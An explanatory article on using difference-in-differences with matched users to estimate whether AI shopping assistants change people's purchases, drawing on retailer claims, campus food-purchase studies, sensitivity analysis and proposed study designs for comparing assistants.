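# Measuring whether an AI assistant changes users' choices: difference-in-differences on matched users in usage logs

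## Why do usage logs not show an assistant's influence directly?

Difference-in-differences on matched users is a statistical design for estimating how much an event changed people's behaviour when nobody assigned the event at random. A researcher matches people who experienced the event with people who did not but were similar beforehand, then compares how much the two groups changed. Economists and health researchers use versions of the design to study minimum-wage laws and insurance reforms. It could also help measure whether an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or a shop's chatbot, changes what its users buy, read, search for or do. The available evidence is usually a usage log, a record of purchases, page visits or chats that a company's systems keep automatically rather than for research.

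A hypothetical supermarket has an assistant in its app. Over the past three months, customers who use the assistant spent 29% of their grocery money on store-brand goods (the retailer's own label), and customers who do not use it spent 27%. These and all later supermarket figures are invented. The gap alone does not show whether the assistant caused it.

The assistant may have raised its users' spending on store brands from 27% to 29%, perhaps by putting those brands at the top of its suggestions. But people who enjoy hunting for bargains may also be more likely to try a new tool for finding them, in which case they would have spent 29% without it. A change in users' lives could also explain the difference. If their rent went up in March, they might have started buying cheaper pasta and asking the assistant for cheap dinners that same month, and they would still have spent 29% without it.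 The log would contain the same two percentages in all three cases. Data from more customers would make those percentages more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

Retailers publish this kind of comparison. On Walmart's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive, John Furner, told investors that customers who use Sparky, the company's shopping assistant, have an average order value about 35% higher than customers who do not. By September, the headline of Business Standard's *AI has improved basket size by 35%, says Walmart CTO Suresh Kumar* (2026) presented a 35% figure as an effect of AI. In November, Best (2026) reported in *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* that use of Sparky had led to a 40% increase. If these figures still come from comparing users with non-users, they do not justify the words "improved" or "drives".

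Amazon's figures for its assistant Rufus (now named Alexa for Shopping, according to eMarketer's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see*) have the same problem. Fortune (2025) reported Amazon's statement that customers who engage with Rufus while shopping are 60% more likely to complete a purchase than those who do not, and Modern Retail (2026) repeated it in April 2026. But someone who has already decided to buy a kettle has more reason to ask which one to get than someone who is only browsing. Amazon also reports "incremental" sales, which should mean sales that would not otherwise have happened, of over $10 billion a year in late 2025 and nearly $12 billion by February 2026. According to ChannelX's *Amazon Rufus on track for $ 10 billion in sales* (2025), however, the earlier total is based on a seven-day rolling attribution window, which normally counts whatever users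 buy in the week after using a tool. Unless Amazon also subtracts what those customers would have bought anyway, the total is too high by that amount.

AI shoppers may have been heavy shoppers to begin with. A survey by an advertising trade body, IAB's *When AI Guides the Shopping Journey* (2025), found that people who use AI for shopping shop online more often, and spend more, than AI users who do not shop with it. This is weak evidence because the survey reached people after they had started shopping with AI. Like usage logs, it cannot show whether they already shopped more or AI led them to do so.

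### The quantity that is missing

What would settle the matter is the store-brand share that the assistant's users would have had, in the same months, without the assistant. This is the counterfactual. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, write $Y_{i,t}(1)$ for the outcome of person $i$ in period $t$ with the exposure and $Y_{i,t}(0)$ for the outcome without it. Any one person has only one of the two in the log. Let $D_i = 1$ for people who take up the assistant and $D_i = 0$ for people who do not, and let period 2 come after onset, the moment when regular use begins. The average effect on the exposed is then

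$$\tau = E[Y_{i,2}(1) - Y_{i,2}(0) \mid D_i = 1].$$

Econometricians call the assistant's average effect on the people who adopted it the average treatment effect on the treated. People who did not adopt it might respond quite differently.

A little algebra connects this to the raw gap in the log:

$$E[Y_{i,2} \mid D_i=1] - E[Y_{i,2} \mid D_i=0] = \tau + \big(E[Y_{i,2}(0) \mid D_i=1] - E[Y_{i,2}(0) \mid D_i=0]\big).$$

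The bracket is the gap that would exist if nobody had used the assistant. It comes from selection, meaning differences between users that lead some to seek the exposure and would have made their behaviour differ anyway. The variables behind selection are confounders. In a one-time comparison, these are variables associated with both the exposure and the outcome, such as the taste for bargains and the rent rise. In the supermarket example, the left-hand side is 2 points, which could be 2 + 0, 0 + 2 or 4 − 2, so selection can hide an effect or create the appearance of one.

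Random assignment makes the bracket zero on average. If the supermarket tossed a coin for each customer and switched the assistant on for heads, bargain hunters and people with rising rents would be split roughly evenly between the two groups. This works even for traits nobody recorded. Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, notes that any single trial can still be unbalanced, especially a small one.

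The supermarket could randomly choose which customers see the assistant. A university researcher or a regulator generally cannot, because the company controls access, and by the time an outsider gets a log, customers have already chosen whether to use the assistant. Outsiders can recruit volunteers instead. ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, describes a study comparing people who shopped with conversational AI and people who used traditional search. The AI group spent more, even though it reported lower trust and found the task harder. Because participants in such a study do a set task, the result doesn't show how much a particular shop's assistant has influenced the customers who chose to use it. Asking those customers to avoid an assistant available on every phone would be hard to enforce.

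### Subtracting one change from another

Suppose the supermarket's log also covers the months before onset, and the researcher calculates the store-brand share for both groups in both periods.

| Store-brand share (invented figures) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 20% | 29% | +9 points |
| Comparison group | 22% | 27% | +5 points |
| Gap, adopters minus comparison | −2 points | +2 points | **+4 points** |

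The earlier months already dispose of one story in its simple form. Adopters were not keener on store brands to begin with; they were two points less keen. Their own rise of 9 points is no measure of the assistant's effect either, since the comparison group rose by 5 points without it, perhaps because food prices went up. Difference-in-differences takes the change in the exposed group minus the change in the comparison group:

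$$\hat{\tau} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{adopters, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{adopters, before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{\text{comparison, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{comparison, before}})$$

$$\hat{\tau} = (29 - 20) - (27 - 22) = 9 - 5 = 4 \text{ points}.$$

Equivalently, the researcher fills in the missing counterfactual. Adopters started at 20% and the comparison group gained 5 points, so adopters would have reached 25% without the assistant. They reached 29%, an effect of 4 points. On these figures, the bracketed term in the earlier equation is 25 − 27 = −2, so the raw gap of 2 points understated the effect by half.

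Researchers usually get the same number from a regression with a constant for each person, a constant for each period, and a term that equals 1 for adopters after onset and 0 otherwise. In the two-period case, the coefficient on that term equals the 4 points calculated by hand. The regression also gives a standard error.

All of this leans on the borrowed 5 points. The assumption that permits the borrowing is parallel trends:

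$$E[Y_{i,2}(0) - Y_{i,1}(0) \mid D_i = 1] = E[Y_{i,2}(0) - Y_{i,1}(0) \mid D_i = 0].$$

The parallel trends assumption is that, without the exposure, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. The groups can differ, and Roth and colleagues point out that the assumption allows selection bias as long as the bias is the same size in both periods. In the model of *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022), each group has a permanent level and each period has a shock common to everyone, and the two subtractions cancel both. A taste for bargains that always adds three percentage points to someone's store-brand share therefore cancels out, even if no log has ever recorded it.

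"The same amount" here means the same number of percentage points. The comparison group rose from 22% to 27%, which is an increase of 5 points, but also of 23%. If the researcher had assumed equal proportional growth, the expected rate for adopters would have been about 24.5% instead of 25%, and the estimated effect would be 4.5 points. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

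Two further assumptions get less attention. The first is no anticipation, meaning that the exposure has no effect before it begins. A customer who delays a big shop until the assistant arrives would violate this, because the "before" figure would already contain some of the effect. The second is that one person's adoption does not affect other people's outcomes. A couple who keep separate accounts but share a shopping list could violate this.

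### Looking at more than two periods

Zeldow and Hatfield (2019) stress in *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences Studies* that nobody can test parallel trends outright, because nobody can observe the path adopters would have followed without the exposure. With only one period before onset, even a partial check is impossible, as *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) notes for the two-by-two case. Several earlier periods allow an event study, which plots the gap between the groups for each period before and after onset. Here are the monthly gaps for two supermarkets.

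| Gap in points (invented figures) | 3 months before | 2 before | 1 before | 1 after | 2 after | 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | −2 | −2 | −2 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Shop B | −3.3 | −2 | −0.7 | +0.7 | +2 | +3.3 |

In both shops the gap averages −2 points before onset and +2 after it, so both yield the same two-by-two estimate of 4 points. In Shop A the gap is flat and then jumps at onset, while in Shop B it grows by about 1.3 points every month throughout. Shop B's customers were already drifting towards store brands before the assistant arrived. A change in the gap before onset, like Shop B's, is called a pre-trend. Finding no pre-trend is only mildly reassuring, because Roth and colleagues warn that tests for pre-trends often have low power, so they can miss a real drift.

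Pre-trends occur in real data. *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (Ham and Miratrix, 2022) revisits a study of what happens to pupils' maths scores when a school's principal leaves, which used records from 2,400 public schools in Missouri. Scores in the schools that lost a principal were already falling in the years before the departure. Comparing these schools with all the others would have counted part of that existing decline as an effect of the departure. The original researchers therefore matched them to schools with similar pupils and a similar decline in scores.

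### Choosing whom to compare

Matching means picking comparison users who resemble the exposed users on characteristics measured before exposure began. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) describes the aim as replicating a randomised experiment as closely as observational data permit. A researcher might pair an adopter aged 34, in a household of two, spending $90 a week, with a non-adopter of about the same age, household size and spending. Close matches are easy to find on three characteristics, but hardly any user has one on thirty.

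Researchers usually get around this problem by matching users on the propensity score, a user's estimated probability of adoption given what the log recorded beforehand. They fit a model that predicts adoption from all the earlier characteristics at once, then pair an adopter whose score is, say, 0.30 with a non-adopter whose score is 0.31. The two users may differ in age or in how often they order. Across many such pairs, though, the two groups should be similar on every characteristic in the model if the model is good.

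Whether they did is the question of covariate balance, and the standard yardstick is the standardised mean difference, the gap between the two group means divided by the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)/2}}.$$

If adopters placed 4.0 orders a month before onset, the comparison group placed 3.5, and the standard deviation in each group is 2, then $d = 0.25$. Some researchers treat anything above 0.1 as a meaningful imbalance, although Austin found no consensus on the cut-off. Unlike a test statistic, $d$ does not grow with the sample size, which matters for usage logs because a trivial difference can be statistically significant when there are millions of users.

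Austin gives a medical example with 9,104 heart-attack patients in Ontario, a third of whom left hospital with a prescription for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Before matching, about 58% of the statin patients had a history of high blood fats, against 19% of the others, a standardised difference of 0.910. After matching on a propensity score built from 24 characteristics, the figures were 47.0% and 46.7%, and the largest standardised difference on any characteristic was 0.030. About a fifth of the statin patients could not be matched and were excluded, so the matched sample is not quite the original population.

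### Why researchers do both

Matching can directly equalise only recorded traits, such as age and past spending, and not an unrecorded taste for bargains. Differencing accounts for that taste if it is stable, but fails when the groups differ in something that makes their outcomes change differently over time. Zeldow and Hatfield show that in a difference-in-differences study, a fixed trait is a confounder only if the groups differ on it *and* its relation to the outcome changes over time.

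Household size could be such a trait in the supermarket. Suppose that when food prices jumped, households of four or more raised their store-brand share by 8 points and smaller ones by 2, whether or not they used the assistant. Half the comparison group lives in large households, so its average rise is the 5 points in the table. Three quarters of adopters live in large households, so their share would have risen by 6.5 points without the assistant, and the estimate of 4 points is 1.5 points too high. Matching on household size corrects this by giving the comparison group the same mix of households as the adopters. The matched group's share rises by 6.5 points, and the estimate falls to 9 − 6.5 = 2.5 points.

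The combined design assumes that, without the exposure, adopters and non-adopters with the same recorded characteristics would have changed by the same amount on average. *Difference-in-Differences when Parallel Trends Holds Conditional on Covariates* (2024) formally sets out this assumption, called conditional parallel trends. It is often easier to believe than parallel trends between two unmatched groups, and the same reasoning underlies a 2021 study of campus food purchases that matched people before comparing their changes. The design also requires non-adopters of every kind found among the adopters. Matching variables need careful choice because matching on past outcomes can itself introduce bias, as Ham and Miratrix show.

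Neither matching nor subtraction accounts for the rent increase that one customer had in March. The log doesn't record rent, so matching cannot look for a partner with the same problem. Subtraction cancels only stable differences, and this customer's rent rose in the month of onset. An event study would show a flat line and then a jump, exactly as in Shop A.

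## How did matched pairs reveal peer influence in campus food purchases?

People who regularly eat together tend to buy similar food. One may have changed the other's habits, or they may have become friends because they already liked the same things, which sociologists call homophily. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him. He might also jump because the two became friends over a shared love of roller coasters, and the same thrill-seeking leads both of them to jump off bridges. Or they might both be standing on a bridge that is falling down. A bystander would see two friends jump in every case, but restraining Joey would keep Ian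 from jumping only if Joey's example matters.

Their formal argument concerns traits that nobody recorded. Let $X_i$ and $X_j$ be the hidden traits of Ian and Joey, $A_{ij}$ their friendship, and $Y_i(t)$ what Ian does at time $t$. The traits shape both behaviour and friendship:

$$Y_j(t-1) \leftarrow X_j \rightarrow A_{ij} \leftarrow X_i \rightarrow Y_i(t).$$

Joey's past behaviour is a clue to his trait. Because Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's trait is a clue to Ian's, and Ian's trait predicts what Ian does next. So Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's behaviour even if neither influences the other. Controlling for Ian's own past behaviour or his recorded traits does not remove this correlation. Shalizi and Thomas conclude that a researcher must either record the traits that matter or make strong assumptions about how they work.

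Difference-in-differences relies on an assumption of this kind, parallel trends, which can fail if a hidden trait starts to matter around the time the friendship begins. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who became friends because both had recently been injured, and whose injuries also changed their weights. The injuries play the same role as the March rent increase in the earlier example, with a friend in place of the assistant.

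### From cash registers to eating partners

In *Formation of Social Ties Influences Food Choice*, Gligorić, White and colleagues (2021) tried to measure peer influence as closely as a purchase log allows. They had records of about 38 million food purchases made between 2010 and 2018 on the campus of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Customers paid for about 18 million of these with a badge that linked the purchase to an anonymous person. The badge purchases covered about 38,700 students and staff, with a median of 188 purchases over 578 days per person.

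To measure diet from purchases, two nutrition epidemiologists independently classified each item using the Swiss food pyramid, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. Healthy items, such as fruit, vegetables, meat, fish and unsweetened drinks, scored 1. Unhealthy items, such as crisps and sodas, scored −1, and items with names too vague to classify scored 0. A person's healthiness score is the average score of everything they bought in a period.

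The log contains no list of friends, so the researchers inferred who ate with whom. They counted two people as eating partners if they paid one directly after the other at the same till, within a minute, on at least ten occasions. The first occasion counted as onset. This rule uses purchases made after onset to decide who enters the study, which can cause bias. New partnerships clustered at the start of the autumn semester, as expected if the method was identifying real acquaintances.

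A campus sustainability challenge offered a better check because its 1,031 participants had signed up in 278 teams. Among the pairs of participants the method identified as eating partners, 72% were on the same team. The other 28% are not necessarily mistakes, since people also eat with friends from other teams. The check doesn't measure how many partnerships the method missed, for instance because friends paid in cash or queued in larger groups. Gligorić and colleagues point out that detecting a partnership late would make the estimate too small, because the "before" period would already include some of the partner's influence.

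### Choosing a comparison group

The simplest study, which would compare people who had a regular eating partner on a fixed date with people who did not, could misjudge a partner's influence. Some of those eating alone may have had a partner the year before and stopped eating together because they preferred their own food. Some of those with a partner may have been eating with the same person for years, so any change in their habits would have happened long ago.

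Drug researchers know this problem well. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) discusses hormone replacement therapy, which several observational studies had linked to fewer heart problems in women after menopause. A randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, then found more cardiovascular events among women who started the therapy than among those who took a placebo. One common explanation is that the earlier studies compared time on the drug with time off it, without following everyone from the start of treatment. If a drug harms some patients early, those patients soon drop out of the group of current users, and the remaining users look healthy.

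A new-starter design (epidemiologists say "new-user" or "incident-user") avoids this by admitting only people with no recent exposure and following them from the day they begin. On campus, these are people who had no regular eating partner and then acquired one. The design still needs a comparison group, and people who keep eating alone are an awkward choice. They have no start date, so the researcher has to invent one. They may also differ from new starters in ways the log does not record, such as how sociable they are or whether they bring lunch from home.

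Gligorić and colleagues therefore used active comparators, people who also begin an exposure but of a different kind. Every focal user in their study went six months without a regular eating partner, then acquired exactly one and no others in the next six months. The study compares focal users whose new partner had a positive healthiness score before they began eating together with focal users whose new partner had a negative one. It matches users who began in the same month because unhealthy food sells better at some times of year than at others.

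Her and colleagues note that active comparators reduce hidden differences as well as recorded ones, since both groups had similar reasons to start a drug. They also warn that doctors may still give the new drug to sicker or healthier patients than they give the old one. The equivalent worry on campus is that healthy eaters choose to eat with other healthy eaters.

### Who ended up with which partner

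A focal user's earlier purchases predicted whether their new partner would be a healthy or an unhealthy eater. The researchers made this prediction with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, and it reached an area under the curve of 0.87. This means that if one person is picked at random from those who later acquired a healthy partner and another from those who later acquired an unhealthy one, the model gives the first the higher propensity score 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful predictor was the focal user's own healthiness score.

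This is a lot of selection, and it remains even though the study included only people who acquired a partner. No single measure of diet seems to account for it. Before matching, the standardised mean difference in healthiness score was 0.301, and that gap alone would give an area under the curve of only about 0.58 if scores followed a bell curve. The rest presumably comes from where people usually ate and from combinations of habits, unless the 0.87 is inflated because the researchers tested the model on the same people they trained it on. The high value also means that many focal users had no close counterpart in the other group.

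The researchers paired two focal users only if their propensity scores were within 0.1 of each other, they had the same favourite shop, and their earlier healthiness scores were on the same side of zero. Users often had several possible partners, and pairing the closest two first can use up someone else's only suitable match. The researchers therefore used maximum-weight matching to find the set of pairs with the greatest total similarity. They measured similarity by Mahalanobis distance, which combines differences on several characteristics while allowing for how much each one varies and how they are correlated. This produced 415 pairs, or 830 people, about 2% of those in the log.

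| Characteristic before onset | Standardised mean difference before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Healthiness score | 0.301 | 0.023 |
| Share of purchases that were meals | 0.207 | 0.075 |
| Share of purchases made at lunchtime | 0.109 | 0.045 |
| Purchases per week | 0.071 | 0.023 |

Gligorić and colleagues set their limit for acceptable balance at 0.2, and the matched groups also pass the stricter limit of 0.1. But these four rows and the favourite shop are a rather coarse summary of how someone eats. Two people with identical entries could differ in whether they care about their health or just dislike sweets. In *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020) inferred each user's preferences from many earlier choices and matched on those. This reduced their estimate of peer influence significantly more than matching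 on the earlier choices themselves and other recorded characteristics. Some of the apparent peer influence in the campus study could likewise reflect tastes that the five summaries missed.

### What changed after onset

Each focal user contributes one healthiness score for the six months before onset and one for the six months after, which makes 4 × 415 = 1,660 data points. The researchers fitted the regression

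$$y_{it} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{healthy}_i + \gamma\,\text{after}_t + \delta\,(\text{healthy}_i \times \text{after}_t) + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where $y_{it}$ is person $i$'s score in period $t$, $\text{healthy}_i$ is 1 for people whose new partner ate healthily, and $\text{after}_t$ is 1 for the period after onset. On average, people with unhealthy partners change by $\gamma$ and people with healthy partners change by $\gamma + \delta$. Subtracting leaves $\delta$, the difference-in-differences estimate.

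The estimated effect was 0.051 (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.076), which is small on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone who buys 39 items would raise their score by about that much by swapping one unhealthy item for a healthy one. In a separate regression on the matched users, a person's own earlier score predicted their later score about three times as strongly as their partner's earlier score did.

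Over six months, people with healthy partners bought 5.71 more healthy items relative to their matches (interval 3.21 to 8.21). They also bought 1.13 fewer unhealthy items, but the interval (−3.04 to 0.78) includes zero. The extra purchases were mostly coffees (about four) and lunch meals (about two). People with unhealthy partners bought about one more soft drink, as well as more pizza, kebabs and, unexpectedly, water.

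Coffee makes the result harder to interpret. Unsweetened drinks count as healthy, so a colleague may qualify as a "healthy-eating partner" partly because they drink a lot of coffee, and part of the effect may be two people going for coffee together. If friends take turns to pay, the log would show a change in purchases when nobody's diet had changed. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have paid for food that others ate.

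The pairs also allow a simpler test that ignores the size of each change and counts only whether a person's score rose.

| Number of pairs | Score rose with healthy partner | Score did not rise with healthy partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Score rose with unhealthy partner** | 126 | 67 |
| **Score did not rise with unhealthy partner** | 103 | 119 |

In 245 pairs both people did the same thing, so those pairs give no information about which partner was better. That leaves 170 discordant pairs. In 103 of them only the person with the healthy partner improved, and in 67 only the person with the unhealthy partner did. Wilson (2026), in *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, explains McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, as a coin toss within each pair. If the kind of partner makes no difference to anyone and chance decides who gets which, the 170 pairs should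 split about 85 to 85. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(103 - 67)^2}{103 + 67} = \frac{1296}{170} \approx 7.62.$$

A common correction for small counts subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring it. This gives $35^2/170 \approx 7.21$ and a p-value of 0.007, which matches the study. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about seven times in a thousand.

The study also reports a chi-squared test with a much smaller p-value, 0.00017, as evidence against no effect. The four counts give this value when one tests whether the two members of a pair tended to rise or not rise together. They did, as expected from good matching and shared seasons, but that has no bearing on whether healthy partners improve people's diets. The relevant p-value for that question is 0.007, from McNemar's test.

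Gligorić and colleagues also found a dose-response pattern. The more the eating partners of two matched focal users differed in healthiness, the more the focal users diverged afterwards, although large differences between partners were rare. The researchers argue that a hidden cause unrelated to eating together would not create this pattern. That seems right, but homophily is related to eating together. Someone who has firmly resolved to eat better may seek out a very healthy partner, while someone with a vaguer intention may seek out a moderately healthy one. This would produce the same gradient without any influence.

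People whose partners ate healthily had an advantage whether they had previously eaten well or badly, and this held over periods of 3, 6 and 12 months. The worst eaters improved most, though the researchers note that this could be regression to the mean.

All these results compare the effects of healthy and unhealthy partners. They don't measure the effect of going from eating alone to eating with a partner, because everyone in the study made that change. $\gamma$ includes any effect common to all partnerships, along with the effects of the season and everything else that changed over the year. We also can't tell from $\delta$ whether healthy partners improved people's diets, unhealthy partners worsened them, or both.

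### How much hidden bias would undo the result?

Matching was meant to make both members of each pair equally likely to get the healthy partner. A sensitivity analysis assumes increasingly unequal odds and checks when the result stops being significant. $\Gamma$ (gamma) is the largest factor by which two matched people's odds of getting the healthy partner may differ. When $\Gamma = 1$, each member has a chance of $1/2$. For larger values, a particular member's chance can be anywhere from $1/(1+\Gamma)$ to $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$.

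In the worst case, bias always favours whoever was going to improve anyway. The person who improved would then have had the healthy partner with probability $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$ in each of the 170 discordant pairs. At $\Gamma = 1.17$ this probability is 0.54, so bias alone would produce an average of about 92 pairs in which the person who improved had the healthy partner, and 103 or more about 5% of the time. Any larger $\Gamma$ raises the p-value above 0.05. Gligorić and colleagues therefore report a sensitivity of 1.17, meaning that the result holds only if the true chances within pairs were between 46% and 54%. This limit is slightly generous because it counts only splits in favour of healthy partners. Under the two-sided test used for the p-value of 0.007, the limit is about 1.12.

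It is hard to judge whether a loading of 1.17 is plausible without thinking of a particular hidden factor. A further step, called amplification, splits $\Gamma$ into two strengths:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\Lambda\Delta + 1}{\Lambda + \Delta}.$$

Here $\Lambda$ is how much the hidden factor multiplies the odds of getting the healthy partner, and $\Delta$ is how much it multiplies the odds of being the one in the pair whose diet improves. The study gives the example of $\Lambda = 2.0$ and $\Delta = 1.6$, which checks out:

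$$\frac{2.0 \times 1.6 + 1}{2.0 + 1.6} = \frac{4.2}{3.6} \approx 1.17.$$

Some students may have decided in September to lose weight. If that decision doubled their odds of falling in with a healthy eater and raised their odds of improving more than their match by 60%, the result would no longer be significant. A factor that multiplied both odds by about 1.8 would have the same effect. Neither seems far-fetched, given how well students' purchases alone predicted their future partner. Explaining the whole effect would take a stronger factor. For bias alone to make 103 to 67 the expected split, $\Gamma$ would have to be 103/67, or about 1.54, which requires a factor that multiplies both odds by about 2.7.

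Hammond's 1964 study of smoking is an example of a robust result. It matched 36,975 heavy smokers to non-smokers, according to *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024). In 122 pairs, exactly one person died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those pairs it was the smoker. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) reports that Hammond's result stays significant up to a $\Gamma$ of 5.59. To produce a $\Gamma$ of even 5, such a gene would have to multiply both the odds of smoking and the odds of dying of lung cancer by 9.9.

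A finding with a low $\Gamma$ can still be correct. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) points out that $\Gamma$ describes the worst bias in any pair, and most pairs may have far less. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that their result is "insensitive to small biases", which is fair if "small" means a few percentage points. The study is stronger evidence of influence than the raw similarity between friends, but a fairly ordinary change in attitude toward food could account for the statistical significance.

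### Copying in the checkout queue

The same log supports a different comparison, which depends less on why two people became friends. In *Food Choice Mimicry on a Large University Campus*, Gligorić, Chiolero and colleagues (2023) tested whether people are more likely to add an item such as a dessert to lunch when a regular companion who paid immediately before them bought one.

The researchers found 509,220 occasions on which two people who often queued together paid within five minutes of each other, with nobody in between. They then paired an occasion on which the person in front bought a given extra with one on which the *same* person did not. Both occasions had to be in the same shop at the same time of day, and the extra had to be available and about equally popular with other customers. Popularity differed greatly before matching, with a standardised mean difference of 1.23, which matching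 reduced to 0.08. Because each pair compares what one person happened to buy on different days, that person's lasting tastes are the same in both.

Across 48,493 matched pairs of occasions, the person behind in the queue bought the extra item 31.3% of the time when the companion had bought it and 17.0% of the time when the companion had not, a difference of 14.2 percentage points. The difference was largest for condiments, at 23.9 points, and smallest for soft drinks at lunch, at 10.1. When the researchers replaced the companion with a random person from the same queue on the same day, the overall difference shrank to 1.1 points. Shared surroundings, such as a tempting dessert counter or a cold day, would affect the whole queue, so they explain very little of the effect.

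This result is more robust to hidden bias than the one about new partners. In *Food choice mimicry on a large university campus*, the journal version of the study, Gligorić, Chiolero and colleagues (2024) report values of $\Gamma$ from 1.43 for a pastry with a morning drink to 7.22 for a condiment with lunch. The result is also narrower, since it concerns copying at the till rather than lasting changes in diet.

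Friends can still agree on dessert before they join the queue. The test with strangers cannot rule this out, because the random replacement was not part of any such plan. The researchers also did not require the person behind to be the same on both occasions, and someone may buy dessert mainly when out with a friend who loves it. They answer the first objection by noting that who goes first makes a difference, which a prior agreement would not explain. The effect also weakens as more seconds pass between the two payments, as expected if people copy what they have just seen.

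## How would the same design be built for an AI assistant?

In the campus study, both people in a matched pair gained a regular eating partner, but one partner ate more healthily than the other. A study of an AI assistant needs a comparable difference in what matched users are exposed to. Researchers could use any of four differences, each suited to a different question.

| Who or what to compare | Question | Main difficulty |
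|---|---|---|
| Adopters and non-adopters | Does taking up the assistant change what people choose? | Non-adopters have no start date and may differ in unrecorded ways |
| Earlier and later adopters | Does starting now, and not some months later, change what people choose? | Something made the earlier group start when it did |
| Users of two assistants, or two versions, that lean towards different products | Do choices move towards whatever the assistant favours? | Users pick their assistant, and its advice varies from user to user |
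| An option the assistant named and a similar one it did not | Does naming a product make people likelier to choose it? | The user's own request helps decide which product comes up |

Comparing adopters with non-adopters answers the question most people have in mind, but it has the problems that the campus study avoided by including only people who gained a partner.

Comparing earlier with later adopters at least excludes people who never want the tool. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, kept only people who took up a chatbot at some point, and compared each week's starters with people who had not yet started. For those who start in week $g$, the effect in a later week $t$ is

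$$ATT_{g,t} = E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{started in week } g] - E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{not started by week } t].$$

This is the same double subtraction, repeated for each starting week, with the week before it as the "before" period. As time passes, fewer users remain who have not yet adopted, which makes slow effects hard to measure. In this study, the estimates become imprecise after about 35 weeks.

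The comparison between named and unnamed options does not depend on whether users adopted the assistant. A customer asks for pasta sauce, the assistant names one of two jars that cost the same and sell equally well, and the researcher checks which one the customer puts in the basket. The same customer could choose either jar on the same day, so a rent increase cannot explain why one did better. The customer's taste can explain it if the request hinted at that taste, because the assistant may have named the jar the customer already preferred.

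### Assistants that lean different ways

The closest equivalent to the two kinds of eating partner is a pair of assistants that favour different products. Everyone in such a study starts using an assistant, so the comparison users are active comparators.

Assistants do lean towards some options over others. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed AI models a mock shop page with eight fitness watches in random positions and told each model to buy one for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. When the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced a preview version, the model's choices changed substantially, and it switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top row. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the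 same test works on them. It measures a lean without involving any user, much as a partner's healthiness score was based on purchases made before the first shared lunch.

Finding users who differ only in the lean they are exposed to is harder with AI assistants. The campus study had many partners, so their other traits had some chance to average out. A comparison of two assistants includes only two leans, and any other difference between the assistants, such as price or how well they search the web, is confounded with the lean.

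An assistant also gives different users different advice. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste identical questions into their own accounts, and put the same questions directly to the underlying models without any user history. When the question asked for five company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers without user history and 35% of the answers from people's own accounts. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the consumer product and the bare model, such as hidden instructions. Either way, the lean a researcher measures from a blank account may differ greatly from the lean a particular user encounters. A student's eating partner may also behave differently with different people, but the student had no influence on the partner's earlier purchases.

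People also choose which assistant they use. The Decoder's *Survey finds Claude's weekly active users in the US skew far wealthier* reports that, in a survey by the research organisation Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, 80% of Claude's users live in households earning over $100,000 a year, against 37% of Meta AI's. Income affects how much store-brand food people buy, but a researcher could match users on income only if the log contains it.

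Many people use several assistants, which makes the contrast between groups even less clear. In the small survey behind *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), only 17.6% of respondents used a single platform. *Beyond Search* (Firullo, 2026) reports less overlap, with about 40% of chatbot users in a US browsing panel using more than one. Comparing two versions of one assistant would avoid the choice between providers. But if the company switches everyone to the new version on the same day, no users remain on the old one for comparison.

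### Users help to produce what they are exposed to

A supermarket customer types "dinner for four under $10", and the assistant suggests store-brand pasta. Another types "something special for Saturday", and the assistant suggests a branded cheese. Each buys what the assistant suggested. A researcher who groups customers by what the assistant suggested will find that those who were offered store brands bought more of them, even if both customers would have bought the same things without the assistant.

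Fresh and Shin (2026) show in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that this problem remains even with random assignment. They imagine an experiment that assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down, and the conversation ends up fairly civil. The troll insults it, and the conversation gets steadily worse. A comparison of civil and rude conversations would therefore partly reflect the difference between therapists and trolls.

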